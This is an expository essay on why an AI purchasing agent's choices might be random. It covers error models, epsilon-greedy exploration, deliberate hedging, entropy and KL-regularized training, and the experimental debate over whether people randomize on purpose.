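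The agent's written reasoning can help locate the fault. If the reasoning favours A on all 100 runs but two orders go to B, something probably went wrong between the conclusion and the order. If the reasoning favours B on 30 runs and those orders go to B, a copying error does not explain them. This evidence is not conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

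### Slips over many steps

An agent that finds suppliers, compares their quotes, fills in forms and pays an invoice may take 50 steps, and it can slip at any of them. If each step goes wrong with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one slip in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

With a 2% slip rate per step, the chance of at least one slip is 18% over 10 steps, 64% over 50 and 87% over 100. For a 90% chance of completing 50 steps without a slip, the rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

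The formula assumes that slips are independent. Selten analysed games in a form that treats each decision point as if it belonged to a separate agent, so that a tremble at one point does not make a tremble at another more likely. But software faults often cluster. If a corrupted prompt ruins every step of 2% of runs and the other runs are perfect, the average slip rate per step is still 2%, but only 2% of runs contain any slip.

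Many slips do no lasting harm. To recover from one, the agent has to notice it in time to undo it. If the agent mistypes a search term, it will probably notice the odd results and can search again. If it names the wrong supplier in a draft order, it can correct the draft. But it cannot recall a completed bank payment or a confidential quote emailed to a competitor. Other slips are easy to reverse but hard to notice. If the agent swaps two digits when copying a part number into its notes, every later step may rely on the wrong number, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the parts arrive.

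If the agent catches and reverses nine out of ten slips, the rate of uncorrected slips falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of at least one in 50 steps falls from 64% to about 10%. The company can also concentrate on the steps that nobody can reverse. If there are only two of these, the chance of a slip at either is about 4%. The company could require the agent to make each irreversible choice twice, in separate runs, and go ahead only if the answers match. With two options and independent slips, both answers would be wrong only 0.04% of the time. Repetition would not help if the agent misread the same confusing label in the same way each time.

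### Random actions by design

Sometimes an agent's designers add trembles on purpose. Many reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, estimate how much reward each action will bring. If a purchasing agent of this kind always took the action with the highest estimate, one late delivery on its first order from B could stop it from ever trying B again, even if B is usually the better supplier. A rule called epsilon-greedy prevents this by making the agent pick an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and take the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

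Epsilon-greedy selection is the constant-error model, with ε in place of $e$. If ε is 0.1 and there are two suppliers, 5% of orders go to the supplier with the lower estimate, however low that estimate is. Designers who want the agent to try bad actions less often can instead use a softmax over the estimates, the counterpart of utility noise. They often reduce ε as the agent learns and may set it to zero once the agent is in use.

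Language models do not normally choose tokens by the epsilon-greedy rule, but the program around a model could apply it to whole actions. The company might send a random 5% of orders to a supplier picked at random, to keep its records on both suppliers up to date. Those orders would not show which supplier the model favours.

Deliberate trembles can also affect the choices an agent makes when it is not trembling. In cliff walking, a standard teaching example, an agent has to cross a grid, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The learning method Q-learning estimates the value of each move as if the agent will always choose the best action afterwards. It therefore learns the route along the edge, and the agent's random moves sometimes send it over. SARSA, another method, takes the random moves into account and learns a longer route, further from the edge. An observer who did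 not know about the random moves could easily misread the detour as a dislike of the shorter route.

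## Deliberate randomization: mixing options as a hedge

An agent that trembles sends some orders to supplier B by mistake and would avoid them if it could. An agent that randomizes deliberately places those orders because it prefers the mixture to either supplier alone. The standard theory of choice under risk rules out that preference.

### Why expected utility gives no reason to mix

Expected utility theory values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent orders from A with probability $q$, the mixture is worth

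$$q\,u(A) + (1-q)\,u(B)$$

A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. If A is worth 0.85 more than B, a 70/30 mixture is worth 0.255 less than ordering from A every time. If the two are worth the same, every mixture is worth that amount too, so the agent may mix but gains nothing by it. The same is true when the options are themselves gambles, because the theory averages over their outcomes in the same way.

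An agent that strictly prefers a mixture to each of its options must value the mixture at more than the average of those options. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, proposed that stochastic choice could come from preferences of this kind. A person who has one fixed ranking of gambles and never makes a mistake could still choose at random if the ranking puts some mixture above each of the options in it.

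### A cautious agent

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, built a general model on Machina's idea. Their agent considers every possible mixture of the options on a menu and picks the one it ranks highest. It cares only about the resulting odds of each final outcome and does not enjoy randomness for its own sake. The model is testable because the choices have to be consistent across menus. If the mixture the agent picks from a second menu was also available from the first, nothing on the second menu may be plainly better than the mixture it picked from the first.

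This leaves open why anyone would rank a mixture so highly. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version of *Deliberately Stochastic*, gave one answer, which they call cautious stochastic choice. The agent has a set $W$ of utility functions for money and is unsure which one to use. For each function it works out a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the function ranks equal to the gamble, and it then values the gamble at the lowest of these sums:

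$$V(p) = \min_{v \in W} v^{-1}(E_p v)$$

Here $E_p v$ is the average of the utility function $v$ over the outcomes of gamble $p$, and $v^{-1}$ converts that average back into money.

In their example, the agent has two utility functions. Under the first, money above €5 adds little utility, and under the second, sums below €2 have very low utility. The first gamble pays €5 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Its certainty equivalents are €4 and €2, so the agent values it at €2. The second gamble pays €12 with a probability of 20% and otherwise €2, and its certainty equivalents are €2.88 and €4. If the agent chooses the first gamble 36% of the time and the second 64%, the mixture has a certainty equivalent of €3.28 under both functions, which is more than the agent's value for either gamble alone.

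All the utility functions agree on the value of a sure sum, so caution lowers only the value of gambles. The same agent therefore tends to give certainty extra weight, a departure from expected utility that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the set of functions is finite, an agent has a strict desire to mix exactly when it has this bias towards certainty.

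In random expected utility, the agent also has several utility functions but follows one at a time, whereas the cautious agent consults all of them for every choice.

### How a hedge could produce 70/30

In a simplified version, suppose the purchasing agent scores suppliers on cost and reliability, where higher scores are better, and judges any plan by the lower of its two average scores.

| Plan | Cost | Reliability | Worse of the two |
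|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The 70/30 mixture is the best plan because any other split lowers one of the averages. The split depends on how well the suppliers offset each other's weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how much better A is. If A cuts its price and its cost score rises from 6 to 7, the agent needs fewer orders from A to keep the average cost score up, so A's share falls to 64%. Under random utility, a better offer from A would raise its share.

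An agent of this kind can also violate regularity, the property that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. Let supplier C score 4 on both criteria. If the menu contains only A and C, the agent always orders from C, since any order to A would pull the average reliability score below 4. If the company adds B, the agent can reach 4.5 by mixing A and B, and it drops C. A's share has gone from zero to 70% because B joined the menu. A and B are attractive only as a pair. (The two gambles above behave in the same way if the agent can also take €3 for certain.)

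Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that such violations are unavoidable in their model, provided that the agent's preferences do not jump when the gambles change slightly. If the agent ever mixes for a reason other than a tie, its choices must violate regularity on some menu and strong stochastic transitivity for some set of options. For example, suppose supplier D scores 0 on cost and 9 on reliability. The agent chooses A over B 70% of the time, and it always chooses B over D because B and D have the same weakness and cannot hedge each other. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to always choose A over D. But A and D can hedge each other, so the agent mixes them 75/25.

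However, the model cannot explain every violation of regularity. An option that is worse than another in every respect never belongs in the best mixture, so adding one should change nothing. The violations that Huber, Payne and Puto reported in people involved such options, so hedging is not a good explanation for them.

As another test, the company could add a broker that passes half its orders to A and half to B at no extra charge. A hedging agent could already split its orders this way without the broker, so A should still end up with 70% of the orders, whether directly or through the broker. If the choices instead follow a softmax at a temperature of 1, and the broker's utility is halfway between A's and B's, A ends up with about 64%.

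### Only one order goes out

The most natural objection is that no run ever receives the 4.5, because each run sends only one order. The worse score is 3, for reliability, if the order goes to A, and 1, for cost, if it goes to B. Judged by the worse score after the draw, the mixture gets 3 on 70% of runs and 1 on the rest, which averages 2.4, while ordering from A every time would get 3. The mixture is therefore a hedge only when it is judged by its expected scores before the draw.

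The reply depends on what the scores mean and on when the company chooses its criterion. Suppose the company will judge the order by only one criterion, and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose also that the scores are utilities in the technical sense, so that someone who cares only about cost is indifferent between a sure 4.5 and a 70/30 draw between 6 and 1. The mixture is then worth 4.5 whichever criterion the company uses, while A alone may be worth only 3. This holds only if the company chooses the criterion without seeing the result of the draw. If an auditor could look at the order first and then pick the criterion that made it look worst, the agent should order from A instead.

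Economists often treat the unknown criterion as the move of an imaginary opponent called Nature. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) mentions a model by Kota Saito that allows for different assumptions about when Nature moves. Whether this kind of hedge makes sense for a single order depends on that assumption.

Another difficulty is that the agent benefits from mixing only if it acts on its first draw. If it draws B and then reconsiders, it would rather draw again, because B alone is worth 1 and a new draw is worth 4.5. The same is true if it draws A. An agent that mixes by sampling the supplier's name has no chance to reconsider, but one that calls a random-number tool and then reasons about the result does.

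A company with hundreds of orders is better off, because its average scores will come close to 4.5 on both criteria. It could get the same averages without randomness, though, by sending seven orders to A and three to B in a fixed rotation. Randomizing is useful here mainly because each run has no record of the others.

### Other reasons to mix

An agent may mix to be unpredictable. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices. Similarly, if supplier A learns that the agent always orders from it, A can raise its price. The averaging argument assumes that the options' utilities are fixed, so it doesn't apply here, where the utilities depend on the agent's probabilities because other people react to those probabilities.

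Mixing can also be a way to explore. Eysenbach and Levine imagine a cookie hidden in one of two jars. A rule that always looks in the left jar may never find it. If the cookie is in jar $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the agent looks there with probability $\pi_i$ on each try, the expected number of tries is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is smallest when each $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of $p_i$. An agent that is 84% sure of the left jar should look there only 70% of the time, and it will need 1.73 tries on average. An agent that remembers where it has looked can try the left jar once and then the right, which takes 1.16 tries on average. As with the fixed rotation of orders, much of the benefit of mixing depends on the agent having no memory.

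People may have further motives. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a model by Dwenger and co-authors in which a person who chooses wrongly feels less regret if the choice was random. Agranov and Ortoleva connect the same researchers' work with an aversion to responsibility, where people hand a decision to an outside device so as not to make it themselves. Someone with this motive values the procedure as well as the odds. If the purchasing agent behaved like this, it might send every order through the broker, even though the broker's 50/50 split is a worse hedge than 70/30. (Experiments do suggest that many people mix on purpose, whatever their motive.)

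### The softmax as a taste for mixing

Random utility produces the softmax formula from Gumbel noise, but a preference for mixing can produce it too. The entropy of a set of probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out they are. It is zero if one option is certain and 0.69 for an even split between two. Suppose the agent has no noise and deliberately chooses its probabilities to maximize expected utility plus $T$ times entropy:

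$$\sum_i p_i u_i - T \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Raising $p_i$ changes this total at the rate $u_i - T(\ln p_i + 1)$. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every option, since otherwise the agent could increase the total by moving some probability from one option to another. So $u_i - T\ln p_i$ is the same for every option, which means $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(u_i/T)$. Dividing each exponential by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the softmax.

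If $T$ is 1 and the utilities of A and B are 0.85 and 0, always ordering from A scores 0.85, an even split scores 1.12, and a 70/30 split in favor of A scores 1.20, the highest possible. An agent with this preference is following it in all 100 runs, including those where it orders from B.

Fudenberg and colleagues study a wider family of models, which they call perturbed utility, in which the agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty that depends on its choice probabilities. The entropy version is the best-known case. The penalty can represent a taste for mixing or the effort of avoiding mistakes. In the second reading, the agent accepts some errors because preventing them would take too much care.

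The company therefore cannot tell from its 70/30 tally whether the agent has noisy values or a taste for mixing. Testing more menus would not separate Gumbel noise from the entropy version, because with the same utilities and temperature both give the same softmax on every menu. More menus can separate either of them from the cautious hedge. Perturbed utility satisfies regularity, so adding B to the menu would never make such an agent order from A more often.

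The amount of utility an agent would give up to keep its randomness is more informative. The agent with a taste for entropy should accept a loss of up to 0.36 in utility rather than always order from A. An agent whose noise consists of mistakes loses an average of 0.25 per order because of them, so it should be willing to give up as much as that for a system that always picks A.

### Training with a reference model

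Developers often train language models with an objective much like this one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training. The penalty is a coefficient $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi_i$ is the trained model's probability of response $i$, $\pi^0_i$ the reference model's and $r_i$ the reward, the objective is

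$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - b \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi^0_i}$$

To find the best probabilities, define a target distribution

$$\pi^*_i = \frac{\pi^0_i \exp(r_i/b)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \pi^0_j \exp(r_j/b)$$

Substituting it into the objective gives

$$b\ln Z - b \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi^*_i}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The second subtracts $b$ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the target. This divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so the optimum is the target, which gives each option $i$ its reference probability times $\exp(r_i/b)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

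Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They also explain that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want.

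*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the formula to an agent's whole sequence of states and actions, and uses the rearrangement above for its proof. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the source of the reward makes no difference, so the result also covers training in which a program checks whether answers are correct.

For the two suppliers, the formula becomes

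$$\ln\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = \ln\frac{\pi^0_A}{\pi^0_B} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{b}$$

Very different training histories can then end in the same 70/30 split:

| Reference model's split (A/B) | Reward for A minus reward for B, divided by b | Trained model's split |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.85 | 70/30 |
| 70/30 | 0 | 70/30 |
| 30/70 | 1.69 | 70/30 |
| 85/15 | −0.89 | 70/30 |

In the last row, training rewarded orders to B more than orders to A, but the agent still favours A because the reference model favoured it so strongly. Real training only approximates its optimum, but even at the exact optimum, the company could not infer the rewards from the agent's choices without knowing the reference model and $b$.

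### Robust to the wrong reward

Spreading probability across options can protect an agent against errors in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that reward plus entropy equals the reward an agent would get if an adversary chose the reward function from a certain set. The adversary sees the agent's probabilities before choosing, and it hurts the agent most by replacing $r_i$ with $r_i - \ln \pi_i$. This gives every option a bonus, which is smaller for options the agent chooses more often. Fudenberg and colleagues derive the same bonuses for an agent that is unsure of its own utilities.

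At 70/30, the adversary adds a bonus of 0.36 to A's original value of 0.85 and a bonus of 1.20 to B's original value of 0. Both suppliers are then worth about 1.20, so it no longer matters which one the agent chooses.

This adversary is strange because it adds bonuses, and its set excludes the original reward function. Eysenbach and Levine accordingly state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, reach the opposite conclusion by analysing a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference is an even split, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant (0.69 for two options), so the best policy is the same. But the set of possible rewards now includes the original one, and the worst case for the 70/30 agent is that A and B are both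 worth 0.51. The mixture is therefore guaranteed an average of 0.51, while an agent that always orders from A could get as little as 0.15. If the original reward was right, the mixture gets 0.59 and always choosing A gets 0.85. This setup seems clearer to me, since a hedge ought to cover the possibility that the first estimate was correct.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested entropy-trained agents on simulated robots. In one task, agents learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then added an obstacle. The agent with standard training always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-trained agent took many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, agents had to insert a peg into a hole. Both kinds succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly, but only the entropy-trained agent could still succeed after a shift of 1.5 or 2 cm,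 and neither could after larger shifts. This protection required a fairly large weight on entropy, and the theorem about changes in the environment applies only if the designer trains on a more pessimistic version of the reward.

### Whose hedge is it?

The designer, who chooses the entropy bonus or the penalty, is usually the one with doubts about the reward. Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper lists a designer's uncertainty about the right reward among the situations where randomized policies help. The hedge is also more useful to the designer across many runs than it is in any single run. If an agent places a million orders, its designer receives something close to the average outcome, so the objection that only one outcome occurs is much weaker.

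The mathematics doesn't require the trained agent to share those doubts. It could learn 70/30 probabilities without representing the other rewards that the mixture guards against. The designer may also not want the mixing to continue after training. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many researchers train with an entropy bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of the agent. Animals often spread their choices in proportion to the expected payoffs. The 2019 paper suggests that evolution favoured creatures that coped well with uncertainty, and if so, an animal could also mix without any reason of its own.

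An agent could still come to hedge for its own reasons, such as a belief that the company should not depend on one supplier. The company could test for hedging by removing the uncertainty, for example by announcing that it will judge the order on reliability alone. An agent that was hedging between the two criteria should then order from B every time, while an agent whose spread of choices was left over from training would probably move towards B but still order from A occasionally. The company could also switch to greedy decoding and provide a random-number tool. An agent that wants the mixture has a reason to use the tool, if it can follow the result faithfully, but one that merely inherited its probabilities does not.

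## Experiments on whether people randomize on purpose

To test whether people randomize on purpose, economists have offered to flip a coin for them, sometimes for a fee. They have also asked people the same question several times in a row, so that anyone who changes their answer does so knowingly.

### Far apart and in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva combined both methods in an experiment with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, which they published in 2017. The students chose between two gambles at a time. Each gamble had four equally likely payoffs in tokens worth five cents each. In three of the ten pairs one gamble dominated the other, in three "easy" pairs one was clearly better without dominating, and in four "hard" pairs neither was clearly better.

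In the first part, every pair came up four times with other questions in between, and nobody told the students to expect repeats. On one of the four occasions, they could also pay one token to have the computer choose between the two gambles by flipping a fair coin. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told the students this in advance.

Only one round from these two parts, drawn at random, counted for payment. If every round had paid out, a student could sensibly have taken the risky gamble once and the safe one twice to build a balanced portfolio. With a single paid round, varying the answers changes only the odds of getting each gamble.

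The table gives an example of each kind of pair, the share of students who gave different answers to the same question at least once, and the share who paid for the coin at least once.

| Kind of pair | Example (payoffs in tokens) | Varied, far apart | Varied, in a row | Paid for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominates | 103 for certain, or 98 for certain | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Easy | 85 for certain, or 12, 14, 16 or 96 | 3% | 6% | 8% |
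| Hard | 10, 10, 90 or 90, or else 32, 45, 45 or 56 | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Any | | 90% | 71% | 29% |

The 90% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes students who changed their answer only once. On any one hard pair, 39% to 51% of students varied their answers when the repeats were far apart, and 33% to 48% did so when the repeats came in a row. With repeats in a row, 30% of students were consistent on all four hard pairs. Given the rates for each pair, only about 12% would have been consistent if students had varied independently from one pair to the next, so some students must have been much more prone to vary than others.

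Asking the same question three times in a row removes the usual sources of noise. Moods and information hardly change within a few seconds, and a person who has just compared two gambles has no need to do so again. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore assumed that a student's utility function stays fixed over the three repeats and that the student gathers no new evidence. Under these assumptions, models of random utility and noisy evaluation allow a student's answers to vary when the repeats are far apart, but not when they are in a row. Eighteen students (23%) showed this pattern, and five (6%) never varied their answers. Another 49 (61%) varied their answers in both cases, which only deliberate randomization predicts. The other eight fitted none of the models.

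Response times give the assumption some support. On hard pairs, students took a median of 7 seconds over the first of three answers in a row and 2 seconds over each of the next two. They answered repeated questions about as quickly when one gamble dominated the other, so they probably spent most of the 2 seconds moving the mouse. When the repeats were far apart, the third answer still took 6 seconds. Students therefore seem to have chosen all three answers at the start when the repeats came in a row.

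The coin tests random expected utility without relying on the assumption. A person who follows one utility function at a time should never pay for a coin flip. Yet 29% of students bought the coin at least once, including three of the 18 whose other answers looked like noise. The fee was only 1 or 2% of the average payoff of a hard gamble, so these purchases show a strict preference for the coin, though they don't show that the preference was strong. But some students who wanted to randomize may have refused the coin because they could vary their answers for free.

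### What the students said

After the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had answered the same question differently when it came up three times in a row. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the replies. They agreed on how to sort the replies of 52 students who had in fact varied their answers. Of these students, 41 (79%) said they had done it on purpose, six said they had changed their minds and one was indifferent. Nobody described it as a mistake. About 70% of the deliberate group mentioned hedging, diversification or a balance between risky and safe gambles, and 10 to 12% wanted to hand over the decision. One student hoped for more tokens "with varied options".

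The students' replies about their choices are weaker evidence than the choices themselves, because no money depended on the replies and people often invent reasons for what they have already done. Still, almost all the students who gave different answers in a row knew that they had.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test can separate the theories only if they assume that nothing random changes between consecutive repeats of a question. A random utility model in which a new shock affects every choice, even when the person knows the question is the same, would fit their data.

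In three further short experiments, students answered a single question three times in a row. In the first, 26 students at the California Institute of Technology faced one of the hard pairs with payoffs ten times as large. Half of them varied their answers, compared with 45% for the same pair in the main experiment. If noise had a fixed size, the higher stakes should have made the answers far more consistent. The result fits deliberate mixing better, though the sample was small and the noise may have grown with the stakes. In the other two experiments, 34% of 47 students varied their answers when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 did so when choosing between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total.

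The cautious model of hedging predicts a link between mixing and the bias towards certainty that Allais made famous. Students who showed Allais-type behaviour were more likely to vary their answers, but the correlation was only 0.19 when questions were repeated far apart and 0.22 when they were repeated in a row.

### Other ways to offer a mixture

Nadja Dwenger and co-authors ran experiments with both repeated choices and a coin. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 overview, 28% of participants chose differently when they faced the same pair twice, and in another experiment 53% let a free coin decide. Dwenger and co-authors also studied a German clearinghouse for university admissions, which required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which would count. There, 14% of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, although they had no strategic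 reason to do so.

In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let 144 students in San Diego mix two gambles in any proportion, whereas a coin flip allows only an even mixture. The students moved a slider between the gambles while a pie chart showed the resulting odds of winning $2, $10 or $30. Over 79 such tasks, 94.4% of students chose a mixture at least once, and 44.6% of all choices were mixtures. Expected utility theory could describe the choices of only one student.

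Feldman and Rehbeck then repeated two of the pairs three times in a row, with the slider limited to its two end positions so that students had to pick one gamble or the other. The share of one gamble in a student's repeated choices correlated with the share the student had set earlier, at 0.42 for one pair and 0.33 for the other. Many students had picked the same gamble every time in both tasks, which raises the correlation without any mixing. With the largest group of these students left out, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.56, the second from only 32 students. Feldman and Rehbeck call the evidence for a link "suggestive but not conclusive".

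In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen put twenty copies of the same choice on one screen and paid participants for one of them. The 84 participants, at Ohio State University, made these choices in four settings: bets where one option dominated, bets against a sure $15, games against opponents whose past moves they knew, and games against people in the room. Participants counted as mixing if they picked no option 18 or more times out of 20. 52% mixed in all four settings and 17% in none, so the tendency to mix looks like a fairly stable trait.

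These participants also mixed when it cost them money. In one question they could bet on an 80% or a 20% chance of $25, with $5 otherwise. Those who mixed took the better bet only about 15 or 16 times out of 20. A cautious hedger would never mix in the dominated bet. Across all questions of this kind, mixers could expect to earn $17.14 and the others $18.35.

Agranov and colleagues tested several explanations with further participants:

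- Some people may believe that a losing bet is "due" to win. In one version a single draw settled all twenty bets, so there was no sequence to guess at, but 45% still mixed in every setting.
- Others may lose sight of the fact that only one choice counts. When participants made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, mixing over dominated bets fell from 64% to 41%. It stayed low when they went back to twenty choices on one screen. Mixing between a risky bet and a sure amount did not fall.
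- Participants may vary their answers because they think the experimenter wants them to. In an online version, a line in bold red type said that they would do the researchers a favour by choosing the same bet all twenty times. It made no detectable difference.

Some mixing over dominated bets is therefore a mistake that people can learn to avoid, but mixing between a risky bet and a sure amount persists in every test.

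Whether people randomize also depends on what is at stake and how the experimenter words the offer. In studies that Agranov and Ortoleva summarize, about a third of participants randomized between keeping €7.50 and giving €5 to each of two people, but only 6% randomized between money and a mug for themselves. In another study, participants could say "I am not sure what to choose" and receive one of two options at random, but did so less than 10% of the time. Early results from a further study suggest that people who like to randomize over gains dislike it over losses.

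### Were the hard pairs simply close calls?

In an article that *Management Science* accepted in November 2025, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that ordinary noise explains most of this behaviour. They begin with the hard and easy pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility could not explain the variation in their data, because the label "hard" remained a strong predictor after they controlled for those differences.

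However, the label and the differences carry nearly the same information. The average payoffs of the two gambles differed by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by 15 to about 60 in the easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had also picked the pairs using a pilot study, in which people split about evenly and answered slowly on the hard pairs but mostly agreed and answered quickly on the easy ones. Noise models predict slow, divided choices when two options have similar utility. A regression that includes the label therefore has little variation left for the utility difference to explain.

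The criticism is right that closeness matters, but closeness alone doesn't explain when people vary their choices. Getting 103 tokens for certain is only slightly better than getting 98 for certain, yet almost nobody ever varied between them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same in their own data, where only four of 103 people were inconsistent on this pair, and they acknowledge that this is a problem for models that add independent noise to each option. Models in which the utility function changes from choice to choice avoid the problem.

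They also object to the assumption about repeats in a row. If the brain computes values noisily, the noise may differ each time, even for a question it answered two seconds ago. Faster answers could reflect familiarity with the screen and the gambles. Announcing the repeats might also suggest to participants that they should vary their answers. The bold red line that Agranov and colleagues added is some evidence against this last possibility, though they used it with twenty choices on one screen rather than three in a row.

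### Do choices add up to the mixtures people ask for?

If people vary their answers because they want a mixture, their repeated choices should resemble the mixture they pick when they can pick one directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this prediction in their first experiment. In Zurich, 103 students chose four times between the two gambles in each of 37 pairs, with other questions between repetitions. Seven pairs came from Agranov and Ortoleva, and 30 were new, most of them of intermediate difficulty. Later, the students saw each pair again and chose one of five urns, which gave the first gamble a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of being selected. These are the same five proportions that four repeated choices can produce.

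There were 3,811 cases, each consisting of one student facing one pair. Students varied their repeated choices in 19% of cases and chose a mixed urn in 25% (945 cases). The proportions in their repeated choices matched those in the urn in only 144 of these 945 cases (15.24%).

Even a person who carries out the chosen mixture perfectly would often fail to match it. Someone who wants 75% of gamble A and makes a new random draw each time will pick A exactly three times out of four with probability

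$$4 \times 0.75^3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.42$$

For an even mixture, the chance of picking A exactly twice in four choices is $6 \times 0.5^4$, or 37.5%. Given the urns that the students chose, the expected rate of matches is about 40%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether matches outnumbered mismatches, which is too strict for someone who draws afresh each time, but the observed rate of 15% is also far below 40%.

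| Urn chosen | Cases | Matches: observed | Matches: expected | Same gamble all four times: observed | Same gamble all four times: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or 75% | 608 | 16% | 42% | 66% | 32% |
| 50% | 337 | 13% | 37.5% | 54% | 12.5% |
| All mixtures | 945 | 15% | 40% | 61% | 25% |

The last two columns show how the match failed. In 61% of the cases where students asked for a mixture, they had earlier picked the same gamble all four times, more than twice as often as random draws would produce. Small slips in choosing the urn would not explain this, because a student who wanted an even mixture but picked an urn that was one ball off would still match 25% of the time. Many people seem to like a mixture when they are offered one but do not create one themselves.

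The reverse comparison is at least as strong evidence against the idea that inconsistency is deliberate. In 352 of the 716 cases (49%) in which students varied their repeated choices, the same students later turned down every mixed urn. Unless they had changed their minds, they had not been varying their choices on purpose.

Inconsistent choices and choices of a mixed urn tended to occur together. Students chose a mixed urn in 51% of the cases where they had been inconsistent and in 19% of the others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this to a common cause. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 additional questions and found that both behaviours became more common as the gap in utility between the options narrowed. On this account, people waver between close options because the comparison is noisy, and accept a mixture more readily because little depends on the choice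 or because deciding is tiresome.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a similar but less convincing argument about Dwenger and co-authors' results. They treat the gap between 28% inconsistency and 53% coin flips as evidence against a deliberate link. But two flips of a fair coin differ only half the time. If 53% of people flipped a mental coin at each of two choices, about 27% would give different answers, close to the 28% in the data. The 28% and 53% come from different experiments, so this match may be luck, but the gap between them is not evidence against a link.

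### Cheaper stakes and dearer coins

The second experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues changed the utility gap directly. They showed 225 people online the same 37 pairs of gambles twice, once as before and once with a 50% tax on every payoff, and offered a free coin flip each time. Halving the payoffs should bring the gambles in each pair closer in utility. Coin flips rose from 4.66% of choices to 5.48%, a small but statistically reliable increase.

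The result fits their account, but the tax also halved the gain from choosing carefully. Some participants may have flipped the coin because they cared less about the outcome, rather than because the difference between the options was harder to see, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

In the third experiment, 221 people online faced the seven pairs from Agranov and Ortoleva eight times each. Four times they had to choose for themselves, and the other four they could use a coin that cost nothing, £0.10, £0.30 or £0.50. They used the coin 11.89% of the time when it was free and 4.48% of the time when it had a fee. Most of the drop came with the smallest fee, as use fell to 5.88% at £0.10 and was still 3.81% at £0.50.

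These figures are shares of choices, so they cannot be compared directly with the 29% in the earlier experiment, which is a share of people. Of the 221 participants, 56 (25%) paid for a coin at least once, about the same share as in the earlier experiment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that these people paid for one only rarely.

Two results from the third experiment are somewhat at odds with a common cause. The utility gap did not significantly predict who would flip a coin, and people who were more inconsistent were hardly more likely to flip one (a correlation of 0.07). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that none of the seven pairs had an intermediate utility gap and that a coin flip cannot produce a 75/25 mixture, so this experiment was a poor test of either relationship.

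They also asked participants about their reasons. Nearly 90% had noticed that some pairs came back, and 84% of those said they had tried to answer consistently. Of the 31 who had not tried to, 12 said they had changed their minds and 10 described some form of hedging. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked about questions repeated in a row, 79% of those who had varied their answers said they did so deliberately. The two groups faced different tasks, and people who know that the same question is coming two more times have a much better chance to plan their answers.

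### Where the two sides agree

The two sides partly agree. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people want to randomize when offered the option, and they call the results from questions repeated in a row convincing evidence of this. Agranov and Ortoleva write in their overview that preferences vary and people make mistakes, and they present the desire to randomize as an additional cause of stochastic choice. In both sets of data, most inconsistency arises when neither option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe these cases as near-ties in utility, while Agranov and Ortoleva hold that a choice can also be hard because each gamble is attractive in a different way.

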